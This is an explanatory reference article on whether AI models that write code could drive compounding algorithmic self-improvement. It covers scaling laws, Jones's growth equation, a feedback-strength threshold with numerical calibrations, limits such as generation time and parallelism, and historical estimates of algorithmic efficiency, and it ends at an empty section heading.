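# Scaling laws for algorithmic self-improvement: can language models that write code build better machine learning tools, and how fast would the gains compound?

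## The loop from better code to better models, and the number that is missing

A scaling law is a fitted curve that shows how a result changes as an input grows. The best-known scaling laws in artificial intelligence relate the quality of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to the computing power used to train it. A scaling law for algorithmic improvement would show how much training methods improve as research effort rises.

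That curve matters more now that language models do part of the research. Claude, the model family made by the American company Anthropic, writes 80 per cent of the company's code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Progress could compound if better models find training methods that produce still better models, or it could slow as the easy discoveries run out.

### Training, loss and ordinary scaling laws

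A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The parameters start out random. A training program feeds the model passages from a huge collection of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely. The predictions become good after the program has repeated this over trillions of tokens.

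This stage is called pretraining. Companies then train the model further to follow instructions or solve problems, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that these methods mostly harness intelligence that pretraining has already produced. A UK government discussion paper on advanced AI likewise traced sophisticated capabilities to plain next-word prediction across varied text.

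Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and the model's score is the average over a test text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. At one in four, the loss would be 1.39. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity, here 8 and 4, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. Loss is therefore the same quantity as log-perplexity.

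Companies rarely publish these figures for their best models. OpenAI published them in November 2026 for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes the test text as a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka welcomed the release as rare transparency from a closed laboratory (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026).

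An ordinary scaling law describes how the loss falls as training compute (the total computing power spent on training) rises. A common form is

L = E + k · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and E is a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers train a series of small models, measure the loss of each, and fit E, k and α to the results.

If the exponent α is 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, and a model's loss is 1.00 above the floor, ten times the compute reduces that gap to 0.89, and a hundred times reduces it to 0.79. Halving the gap takes about a million times the compute (2^20). The improvement is dependable but gets very expensive. Still, a company can use cheap training runs to estimate roughly how much a costly one will lower the loss.

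### Algorithmic efficiency and the tools that raise it

Each such curve describes one training method. A better method shifts the curve, so that reaching the same loss takes less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability. If an old method needs 300 units of compute to reach some loss and a new method needs 100, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

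Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that triples its efficiency and doubles its chips has six times the effective compute. On the illustrative curve above, that reduces the part of the loss above the floor by about 9 per cent.

Between 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700, Cunningham and colleagues report. That is about two and a half times a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the yearly gain inside individual companies nearer to four times, according to *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. The two figures measure different things. A change that saves two thirds of the compute on a small model may save more or less on a large one, and GPT-2's loss doesn't capture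 most of what people now want from a model.

Much of the gain comes from software that a language model can read and rewrite:

| Tool | What it is | What an improvement achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Low-level code that runs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a particular chip | The same arithmetic in less time |
| Optimiser | The rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters | Fewer training steps to a given loss |
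| Architecture | The layout of the network and the routes that information takes through it | Better predictions for the same compute |
| Data pipeline | Programs that collect, filter and mix the training text | Less compute wasted on repeated or worthless pages |
| Training recipe | The settings of a run, such as model size, amount of text and size of each step | A better result from a fixed budget |
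| Scaffold | The program around a finished model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working | Better work from the same model, without retraining |

These improvements do not all show up in the same measurements. A faster kernel does the same number of arithmetic operations in less time, so it shows up only in measures based on training time. A better scaffold has no effect on pretraining loss, but it can turn a mediocre research assistant into a useful one.

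Kernels suit automated search because a computer can check whether new code gives the right answer and measure whether it runs faster. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a testing environment for code that runs on Ascend, a Chinese family of AI chips. The environment compiles a model's code, checks it, times it and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best there, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3. Ideas for a new architecture are harder to judge because a design that outperforms others in a small network may do worse than them in a large one.

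Few of these improvements are dramatic. Hyperdimensional describes the work as a grind in which small and medium-sized gains add up. Ten independent changes that each cut compute by a tenth would together reduce it to about 35 per cent of the original, nearly tripling algorithmic efficiency.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company has just finished training a model. Its engineers place the model in a scaffold, give it the code of the last training run, and ask for a version that reaches the same loss with less compute. The model writes a variant of the optimiser, tests it on small networks, which uses up experimental compute, and compares its loss with that of the old optimiser at equal compute. Most variants fail. The engineers, or the model, test the rest on larger networks and add whatever still helps there to the recipe for the next full run. That run uses the same chips as before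 but produces a model that predicts better, and the engineers then use the new model to continue the search.

Parts of this loop already exist. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one of its models had improved the efficiency of its own training, and OpenAI said in 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex had helped build itself. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and it expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments because research has many other bottlenecks.

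The loop speeds up only if a model with a lower loss is also a better researcher, and a better researcher finds improvements faster. Neither is guaranteed. For example, a model could become much better at predicting code without choosing much better experiments. In a research note, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, calls the effect of model capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the chain.

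### Helping, replacing and accelerating

Arguments about the loop often conflate three claims: that AI helps with research, that AI does all the research, and that progress speeds itself up.

Researchers interviewed for the newsletter The Attack Surface agreed that AI can improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process. Of the 21 who gave a clear view, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI systems can match the labour of human AI researchers.

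Full automation is a much stronger claim, and its definition varies. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI that can, by itself, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might reach that point and still keep its researchers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has proposed finer gradations, quoted in Cunningham's (2026) survey of the field's vocabulary, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. At "adequacy", AI can just barely keep a line of work going without people. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people. At "supremacy", the work would go faster without the people.

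Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities while staff, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. In their models, this requires feedback with a combined strength above one. Replacing every human researcher with AI wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because progress could still slow year after year if each discovery made the next one harder. A laboratory full of people could also accelerate if the help they got from AI improved fast enough.

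The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is used in several senses. Simon Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* traces a narrow one to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2008 meant a system that rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, told *TIME* that RSI "in the broadest sense" is "a present phenomenon", as Transformer reports. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, also of Anthropic, reserve the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and say that AI has not reached that point, in a passage quoted by Cunningham. In 2026, people at the same company could therefore differ on whether RSI had begun while agreeing on the facts. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI autonomously builds its successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding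 speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues chose to ask about self-sustaining acceleration instead, because there is a test for it.

### The missing curve

In 1965, long before language models could write code, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

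Good's argument doesn't account for diminishing returns. Better machines may design even better ones, but the next improvement may also be harder to find than the last. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers formulated the hidden premise as a "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good's argument needs a premise like this, but he gave no evidence for it.

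Made-up numbers can show how much depends on the premise. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency yields models that do research twice as fast. If the next doubling requires three times as much research as the last, it will take 1.5 times as long, even with the faster researchers. If it requires only 1.5 times as much research, it will take three quarters of the time.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. A company can use an ordinary scaling law to estimate how much a model will improve with more compute. There is no comparable, agreed law for the effect of more research effort, so there is no reliable way to predict whether the loop will compound or fade. Hyperdimensional illustrates the range of possibilities. It starts with Amodei's figure, which it writes as a gain of 400 per cent a year, and imagines ten times as many researchers, most of them automated. The yearly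 gain might then be 4,000, 800 or 480 per cent. If the gain grows as a power of the number of researchers, those outcomes correspond to exponents of 1, about 0.3 and about 0.08. All three are hypothetical, and even the right exponent would not account for how much harder the search becomes as discoveries accumulate.

The curve is hard to measure because a company can't repeat a year of research with ten different staffs, the way it can train the same model at ten different budgets. Research effort also mixes people, AI labour and experimental compute in changing proportions, and much of the data is secret. Cunningham and colleagues list among the biggest unknowns how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how research spending is divided between the inputs, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development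 inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. Those figures would help measure the effort side of the curve, but they would not show how much algorithmic efficiency that effort produced.

Outsiders have been asking for such evidence for some time. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, drew on a July 2025 expert workshop to identify what new evidence could help predict how far automation will go. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Technical primer* on 30 November 2026. It warns that faster progress could bring forward capabilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and could outrun the work of measuring capabilities, assessing risks and testing safeguards, though it also notes reasons progress could slow down.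 On the same day, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI development might soon involve little or no human input, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Companies have tied some of their commitments to the pace of progress. A threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies once capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research, if automation is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets a METR investigation of Anthropic as showing that the company has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" it. The public version of METR's report is partly redacted. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full text, Anthropic's Pip White (2026) declined on 4 December, saying the missing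 details could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

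## The condition under which the loop would sustain itself

Economists knew a version of this problem long before AI. Research makes an economy more productive, and a more productive economy can pay for more research, but each new idea seems to take more work than the last. Cunningham and colleagues start from Charles Jones's 1995 model of this tension and add a link specific to AI, from better algorithms back to the labour that finds them.

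### Jones's growth equation

Applied to AI, Jones's equation gives the speed at which algorithmic efficiency rises:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is its increase per unit of time, R is research effort, and δ is a constant for how productive a unit of effort is. The exponent λ is at most one because two teams working at the same time often find the same thing, so doubling the effort may less than double the pace. The exponent β measures how much harder the search gets as discoveries accumulate. Economists call the first effect "stepping-on-toes" and the second "fishing-out", as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

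An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. In a power-law formula, it is the input's exponent. One per cent more research effort therefore raises the pace of improvement by λ per cent, and one per cent more efficiency changes it by 1 − β per cent.

Whether progress speeds up depends on the growth rate, which is dA/dt divided by A. Suppose research effort stays fixed. If the elasticity of the pace with respect to A is below one, the growth rate falls as A rises, and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before, though progress need not stop. If the elasticity is exactly one, doublings come at regular intervals, and if it is above one, each takes less time than the last. Cunningham and colleagues report that the elasticity is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress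 has required more and more researchers. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest an elasticity below one, as long as AI itself adds nothing to the research.

In the simplest case, λ and β both equal one. The formula becomes dA/dt = δ · R, and a fixed team adds the same amount of efficiency every year. If its first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. To keep doubling its efficiency every year, a company has to double its research effort every year.

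The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, measured when efficiency grows at a constant rate. In this simple case it is one. In general it is λ/β, because the growth rate of efficiency, δ · R^λ · A^(−β), stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A.

### Closing the loop

Now let models do part of the research, while staff and chips stay fixed. Write M for the models' capability. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips and so raise M, and better models raise research effort without a single new hire. Suppose that one per cent more A raises M by v per cent, and that one per cent more M raises R by u per cent. One per cent more A then raises research effort by u · v per cent, which quickens the pace of improvement by λ · u · v per cent. With the direct effect of A included, the total elasticity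 is

1 − β + λ · u · v

Progress accelerates when this is greater than one, which means when λ · u · v is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition in the form that Cunningham and colleagues try to measure:

(λ/β) · u · v > 1

The product on the left is the feedback strength. The return to research, λ/β, measures how much progress extra effort yields once the easier discoveries are gone. The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, v, measures how much better a model becomes when improved methods get more out of the same chips.

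The response of research effort to capability, u, is the extra research that a company gets done with the same people and chips because its model is better. It combines two effects that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates. A more capable model can do tasks that its predecessor failed at, while a more efficient one does more work per chip, much as if there were more AI researchers.

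Because the factors multiply, one small factor is enough to weaken the whole loop. A model might write flawless code and still add little to research effort if researchers are waiting for experiments to finish.

The condition becomes simpler if AI does all the research and every discovery makes models cheaper to run. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) works through such a case. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can support, so u · v equals one. Whether progress accelerates then depends only on the return to research, and it does so if λ is greater than β.

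This is why economists argue so much about the return. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* found that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. That would put the return above one, which in Forethought's model would start an explosion once AI can do all the work. Cunningham and colleagues use a return of about one, which would put a fully automated laboratory right at the threshold for an explosion.

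Ord points out that this simple case describes an explosion of labour, with more and more AI researchers who are no cleverer than before. A company could also put some of the effort into making them cleverer, so he treats the model as something like a lower bound.

Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, reached a similar threshold by a different method in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). Burtsev tracks a small extra gain in capability over the following development cycles. The gain grows if the boost it gives to later research, after losses in testing and deployment, outweighs the rate at which progress gets harder. Otherwise it shrinks to nothing.

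In this model, more money or staff can speed up progress without moving the laboratory across the threshold. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself, and a laboratory that has just crossed the threshold may look the same as before.

In Burtsev's model, a group of companies can also cross the threshold when none of them could alone. Suppose each gain at either of two laboratories leads to further gains 0.6 times as large in house and 0.5 times as large at the rival, through papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. The gains would fade at either laboratory in isolation, but together the two have a strength of 1.1, which is above the threshold. An estimate based on a single company can miss this effect.

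### Fifteen per cent against nine

Cunningham and colleagues put provisional numbers into the condition. To estimate the return to research, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year. They base the figure for effort on the growth of staff and experimental compute. The return is the ratio of the two growth rates, ln 3 / ln 3, or one.

The other two factors require a measure of capability. The authors use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research institute Epoch AI fits to results on many benchmarks. Across past models, multiplying training compute by e, about 2.7, is associated with a rise of roughly 6.5 points, and doubling it with a rise of about 4.5. The authors assume that an algorithmic gain raises the ECI as much as the same multiple of chips would, which gives a capability response of 6.5.

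The remaining factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point must make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

The estimate of the actual figure starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Measurements of how much AI helped engineers at the time varied and did not conclusively show any gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the company's engineers reported that using Claude quadrupled their output. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

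The feedback strength is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or 0.585, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes research effort about one and a half times as large. With a return of one, the loop would sustain itself only if each doubling of efficiency also doubled research effort.

The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average for the period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and note that faster engineers speed up only part of research. They cite an earlier estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour had the same weight in research effort, quadrupling it would multiply total effort by only about 1.6 (the cube root of four). The gain would then be 3 per cent per ECI point, and the feedback strength would be about 0.2.

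A higher return to research would push the result the other way. The authors' list of estimates includes one in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. If research effort still only tripled, the return would be ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the same 9 per cent would give a feedback strength of about 1.2. The published estimate therefore does not settle which side of the threshold the loop is on. In the research note from METR, two of the authors call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

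Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate u, the response of research effort. A company that spends its budget efficiently would buy each input until an extra dollar spent on any of them brought the same gain. Each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. On this reasoning, u is the share of the research budget spent on inference compute (running AI workers), multiplied by the rate at which better models can substitute for more workers. Older studies put that rate between 0.15 and 0.3 per ECI point.

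Even at 0.3, the company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI workers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 it could not reach it. No company has published the share of its research budget that it spends this way. The method may also undervalue a model that can do things no number of earlier models could have done.

### Why the figure is probably rising

A long-run average can hide a recent change. Suppose the first eight of those 16 points each made research 3 per cent more productive. To reach the same fourfold total, the last eight must each have added about 15 per cent, which is close to the threshold. The average would still be 9 per cent.

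Cunningham and colleagues expect a pattern of this kind but don't claim to know how steep it is. They write that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An early model that could barely finish a sentence was no use for research, however much it improved on its predecessor. Once a model can run an experiment, a further improvement may save a researcher days of work.

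OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months, though the share may still be small if it started out tiny. If companies spend sensibly, the increase suggests they now get much more from AI workers than before. It also makes the return to research harder to estimate, because OpenAI's total research effort was growing faster than the authors assumed.

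### What the number does to the calendar

In the earlier simple case, improvements arrive in proportion to research effort, so λ and β are both one. With feedback strength s, research effort grows as A^s, and the equation becomes dA/dt = k · A^s, where k is a constant. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then takes 2^(1−s) times as long as the one before. This factor is 1.33 when s is 0.585 and 0.87 when s is 1.2.

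If the first doubling takes twelve months and the company never adds a person or a chip, the later ones come as follows:

| Doubling | Strength 0.585 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 16 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Third | 21 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Fifth | 38 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 160 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
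| All ten together | 50 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

After two doublings of algorithmic efficiency, the accelerating laboratory is only a few months ahead of the slowing one, a gap that would be hard to detect in noisy measurements. After ten doublings, when efficiency has increased about a thousandfold, it is more than four decades ahead.

A loop with a strength below one can still matter a great deal, because companies keep adding people and chips. At 0.585, each gain from outside leads to a second gain 0.585 times as large, then a third 0.585² times as large, and so on. Together they come to 1 + 0.585 + 0.585² + …, or about 2.4 times the original gain. If new staff and chips alone would sustain 30 per cent growth a year, the loop would eventually raise that to about 72 per cent, provided the outside inputs kept growing at the same pace. Ord makes a related point about danger, that a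 constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human progress into every year, even without further acceleration.

When the strength is above one, the waiting times between doublings have a finite sum, even though there are infinitely many of them. With a strength of 1.2, the waiting times in years are 1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + …, which add up to 1 / (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7. Under this equation, efficiency would double infinitely often before the end of the eighth year.

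*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general rule. If capability I starts at I₀ and grows at a rate of at least a · I^p, with p above one, it reaches infinity no later than time I₀^(1−p) / (a · (p − 1)). For the example here, with p = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes one year, the rule gives the same 7.7 years.

Growth can accelerate much faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* includes a calculation in which the growth rate rises as A^0.39, so each doubling of A takes about three quarters as long as the last. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting level after eight or nine doublings, and nine doublings together take less than four times as long as the first.

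### Delays, ceilings and crowded research

Nobody expects infinite efficiency, so the equation must stop fitting before that point. Ord argues that a likely reason is the generation time, his term for how long it takes to go once around the loop. Jones's equation treats feedback as continuous, but in a company it comes in separate rounds. If each round takes at least a week, for example, only finitely many fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. For the series above to play out in full, the generation time would also have to shrink towards zero fast enough.

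Ord says a model can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a new way of making chips takes decades. The quick parts of the loop cover only a small fraction of what makes a model good at research, so he expects their gains to run out if nothing else changes. He describes a possible course in which progress first grows exponentially at human speed, accelerates as AI shortens each round of improvement, settles into a much faster exponential when the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally levels off.

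In Burtsev's model, however much a laboratory spends, the growth rate of a small extra gain cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the feedback strength, divided by the length of the development cycle. With a feedback strength of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. Halving the cycle halves that minimum. Burtsev also expects the feedback strength of any given approach to AI to fall back below one as the remaining improvements get harder to find, unless a scientific advance opens up new ones.

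Another limit involves λ, the exponent for research effort. Jones's equation keeps λ constant, which implies that a company could make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell, a co-author of the main paper, finds this implausible. Engineers have to find, build and test one improvement before they can start on the next, so no number of them could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes.

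Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research can usefully be done in parallel, and better tools can raise that ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, an explosion may still happen but take longer, or automation may lead to faster growth that never accelerates further. AI researchers can start from identical knowledge without years of training, and they can share code and experiment logs, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents only duplicate each other's work.

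Because of these limits, a single measurement of feedback strength, such as 1.2 today, can show that progress is accelerating now but not how long the acceleration will last. Ord accepts such a measurement as limited evidence for an explosion, and would also track how the strength changes and how far companies can shorten the generation time.

### Narrow skills

So far M has stood for capability in general, but the loop needs only the abilities used to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider a case where only these "narrow" capabilities accelerate, while the "broad" ones that matter to most of the economy lag behind.

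Self-sustaining acceleration is most likely in easily checked work, such as writing kernels or proving theorems, because a model can learn from thousands of scored attempts. The authors think it is more likely in the near term for narrow capabilities than for broad ones. Software, games and mathematics might then advance quickly while fields where results are harder to check hardly improve.

For broad capabilities, the condition includes one more term, the change in how strongly they respond as algorithmic efficiency rises. Suppose the total elasticity of the narrow loop is 1.2, so efficiency accelerates, but each one per cent gain in efficiency weakens the response of broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent. The sum is then 0.9, and broad progress slows down even though algorithmic progress is accelerating. This could happen if companies ran short of good training data for the relevant skills.

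The response need not weaken like this. Capability scores have risen in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute over many orders of magnitude, from which the authors infer that the extra term is close to zero. But a benchmark score is not the same as usefulness in the wider economy. Narrow progress could also lead to broader progress, for example if a system built to score well on benchmarks found a way to learn from far fewer examples.

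The choice of metric can make a narrow acceleration look broader than it is. Ord gives the example of the average time between a system's mistakes. As the system approaches perfect reliability at some type of task, that time goes to infinity, while the share of correct answers approaches 100 per cent. METR's time horizon, which is based on the length of the tasks a model can finish, behaves somewhat similarly. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test but might still lack other skills.

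### Growth spurts

Within the research itself, AI will probably help more with some components of training than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce temporary spurts of progress.

Take two steps that every training run needs, and suppose that their computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps, overall efficiency follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

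Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so that A is 1 and each step uses half the compute. AI then makes the second step ten times as efficient, raising A₂ to 20. The first step still uses 0.5 of the original compute and the second now uses 0.05, so A rises to 1.82. Another tenfold improvement to the second step raises A only to 1.98. A stays below 2 unless the first step improves too.

As the second step improves, further improvements to it raise overall efficiency by less. At the start, a one per cent improvement in that step raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent. After the first tenfold gain in the step, the same improvement adds 0.09 per cent, and after the second, only 0.01 per cent. A feedback loop that runs through that step weakens at the same rate. Its strength may well have been above one at the beginning, and an observer who measured it then would have seen a real acceleration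 that was about to stall.

A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, perfect code can only double its speed. Yet the authors would expect AI to help most with components that, like kernels, are easy to check. The spurt would continue if AI started to speed up work on whatever had become the bottleneck. The kinds of improvement AI is making therefore matter, as well as the number.

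### The loop through revenue

Better models also bring in money, which companies spend on chips and data that make the next models better. The supply of chips is then no longer an outside input. For the whole process to sustain itself, the strength of the algorithmic loop, plus the gains from larger training runs and more data, plus the gains from more compute for experiments and AI researchers, must exceed one. If the algorithmic loop contributes 0.6, the gains funded by revenue must contribute more than 0.4.

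Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated that part, which depends on five more elasticities. The evidence they collect suggests a strong effect within AI companies and a weak one in the wider economy. Revenue at the leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, although investors still fund most of their spending. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

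Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use a simple simulation of the combined loops. When AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, simulated growth goes to infinity within six years. The result shows how loops that might each fade alone can reinforce one another. They do not predict when AI will reach that degree of automation, and the real-world limits discussed earlier also apply to this infinite growth.

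The wider loops may be more likely to sustain themselves, but they are slower. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that the software loop can sustain acceleration alone at about 50 per cent. The figure is about 65 per cent for better chip technology and about 80 per cent for producing more chips. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* finds that the delays increase in the same order, from the time needed to train new models in the software loop to the time needed to build new factories in the production loop. Local politics can add further delays. Opposition from residents ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

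### Do ordinary scaling laws rule out take-off?

*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, an online post from about 2022, argues from scaling laws that rapid take-off through scaling alone is unlikely. It compares intelligence to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each neutron releases more than one further neutron on average. Intelligence would likewise explode if k, the number of further units of intelligence that each unit allows a system to gain, were above one. The post concludes that k is below one because scaling laws are strongly sublinear, with performance rising much more slowly than compute and data.

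Feedback strength depends on how much a reduction in loss increases research effort, so a sublinear scaling law does not by itself keep the loop below the threshold. On the illustrative curve from the start of this reference, with an exponent of 0.05, doubling effective compute reduces the part of the loss above the floor by only 3.4 per cent. On the calibration above, the same doubling adds 4.5 ECI points and makes research effort about one and a half times as large. If each point instead increased research effort by 15 per cent, doubling effective compute would roughly double research effort, and the loop would be at the threshold under the same scaling law.

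Changing the unit of capability does not change this. When capability is measured by loss, it hardly responds to efficiency, but each per cent of improvement goes with a large change in research effort. When it is measured in ECI points, it responds strongly to efficiency, but each point has a smaller effect on research effort. Only the product of the two responses matters, and it is the same in both units, but a scaling law supplies only one of them.

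The argument also holds the training method fixed, while the loop works by finding better methods. In the framework of Jafari and colleagues, runaway growth requires the exponents for compute and algorithmic efficiency to sum to more than one. A small exponent for compute doesn't determine the exponent for algorithmic efficiency.

The argument still holds in a narrower case. If a company kept its methods fixed and could improve its models only by buying compute, the loop would fade unless better models earned enough to cover the rapidly growing bills. The post names the link from lower loss to more compute as its main uncertainty, and acknowledges that scaling might carry a model past some threshold where stronger self-improvement begins.

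The author did not treat k as a constant either. A footnote says that returns probably depend on how intelligent the system already is, and a reply in the comments calls them "almost definitely not consistent across scales". The post had almost no evidence about models that write better machine learning tools, because no automatically designed method was in wide use at the time. It asked researchers to work out the scaling laws for that case as soon as possible.

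## What the historical record says about returns to research

Researchers can estimate the return to research, one of the three factors in the feedback strength, using data from the years before AI did much of the work. The estimate requires the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Both are hard to measure, and some apparent algorithmic gains depend on bigger computers.

### Progress as a remainder

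Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly. They collect the release dates, training compute and performance of models from different years, then fit a scaling law to the data. They use the law to predict how much a later model should gain from its extra compute, and attribute any further improvement to better methods. Economists measure productivity growth in much the same way, as the growth in output that remains after accounting for extra workers and machines.

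Suppose a model from 2020 needed 90 units of compute to reach some loss and a model from 2022 reached the same loss with 10. Compute efficiency would have grown ninefold in two years, or threefold a year. Two models rarely have exactly the same loss, so researchers have to use the scaling law to estimate how much compute each would need to reach the same one.

The standard estimate dates from 2024, when Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI analysed hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain a year. Over the whole period, the gain was about 22,000-fold. The original 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho reports that with newer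 data the interval for the yearly gain is 1.5 to 64 times.

A remainder contains everything the scaling law leaves out, including mistakes. The 2024 analysis assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. If the companies with the best methods also buy the most compute, the fit can attribute gains to the wrong cause. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

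The remainder also includes better training text. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most "algorithmic" progress is really progress in data, as developers moved from raw web pages to filtered text and text written by other models. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, is one form of this. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation looks like an enormous gain in efficiency because that figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

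### From three times a year to ten

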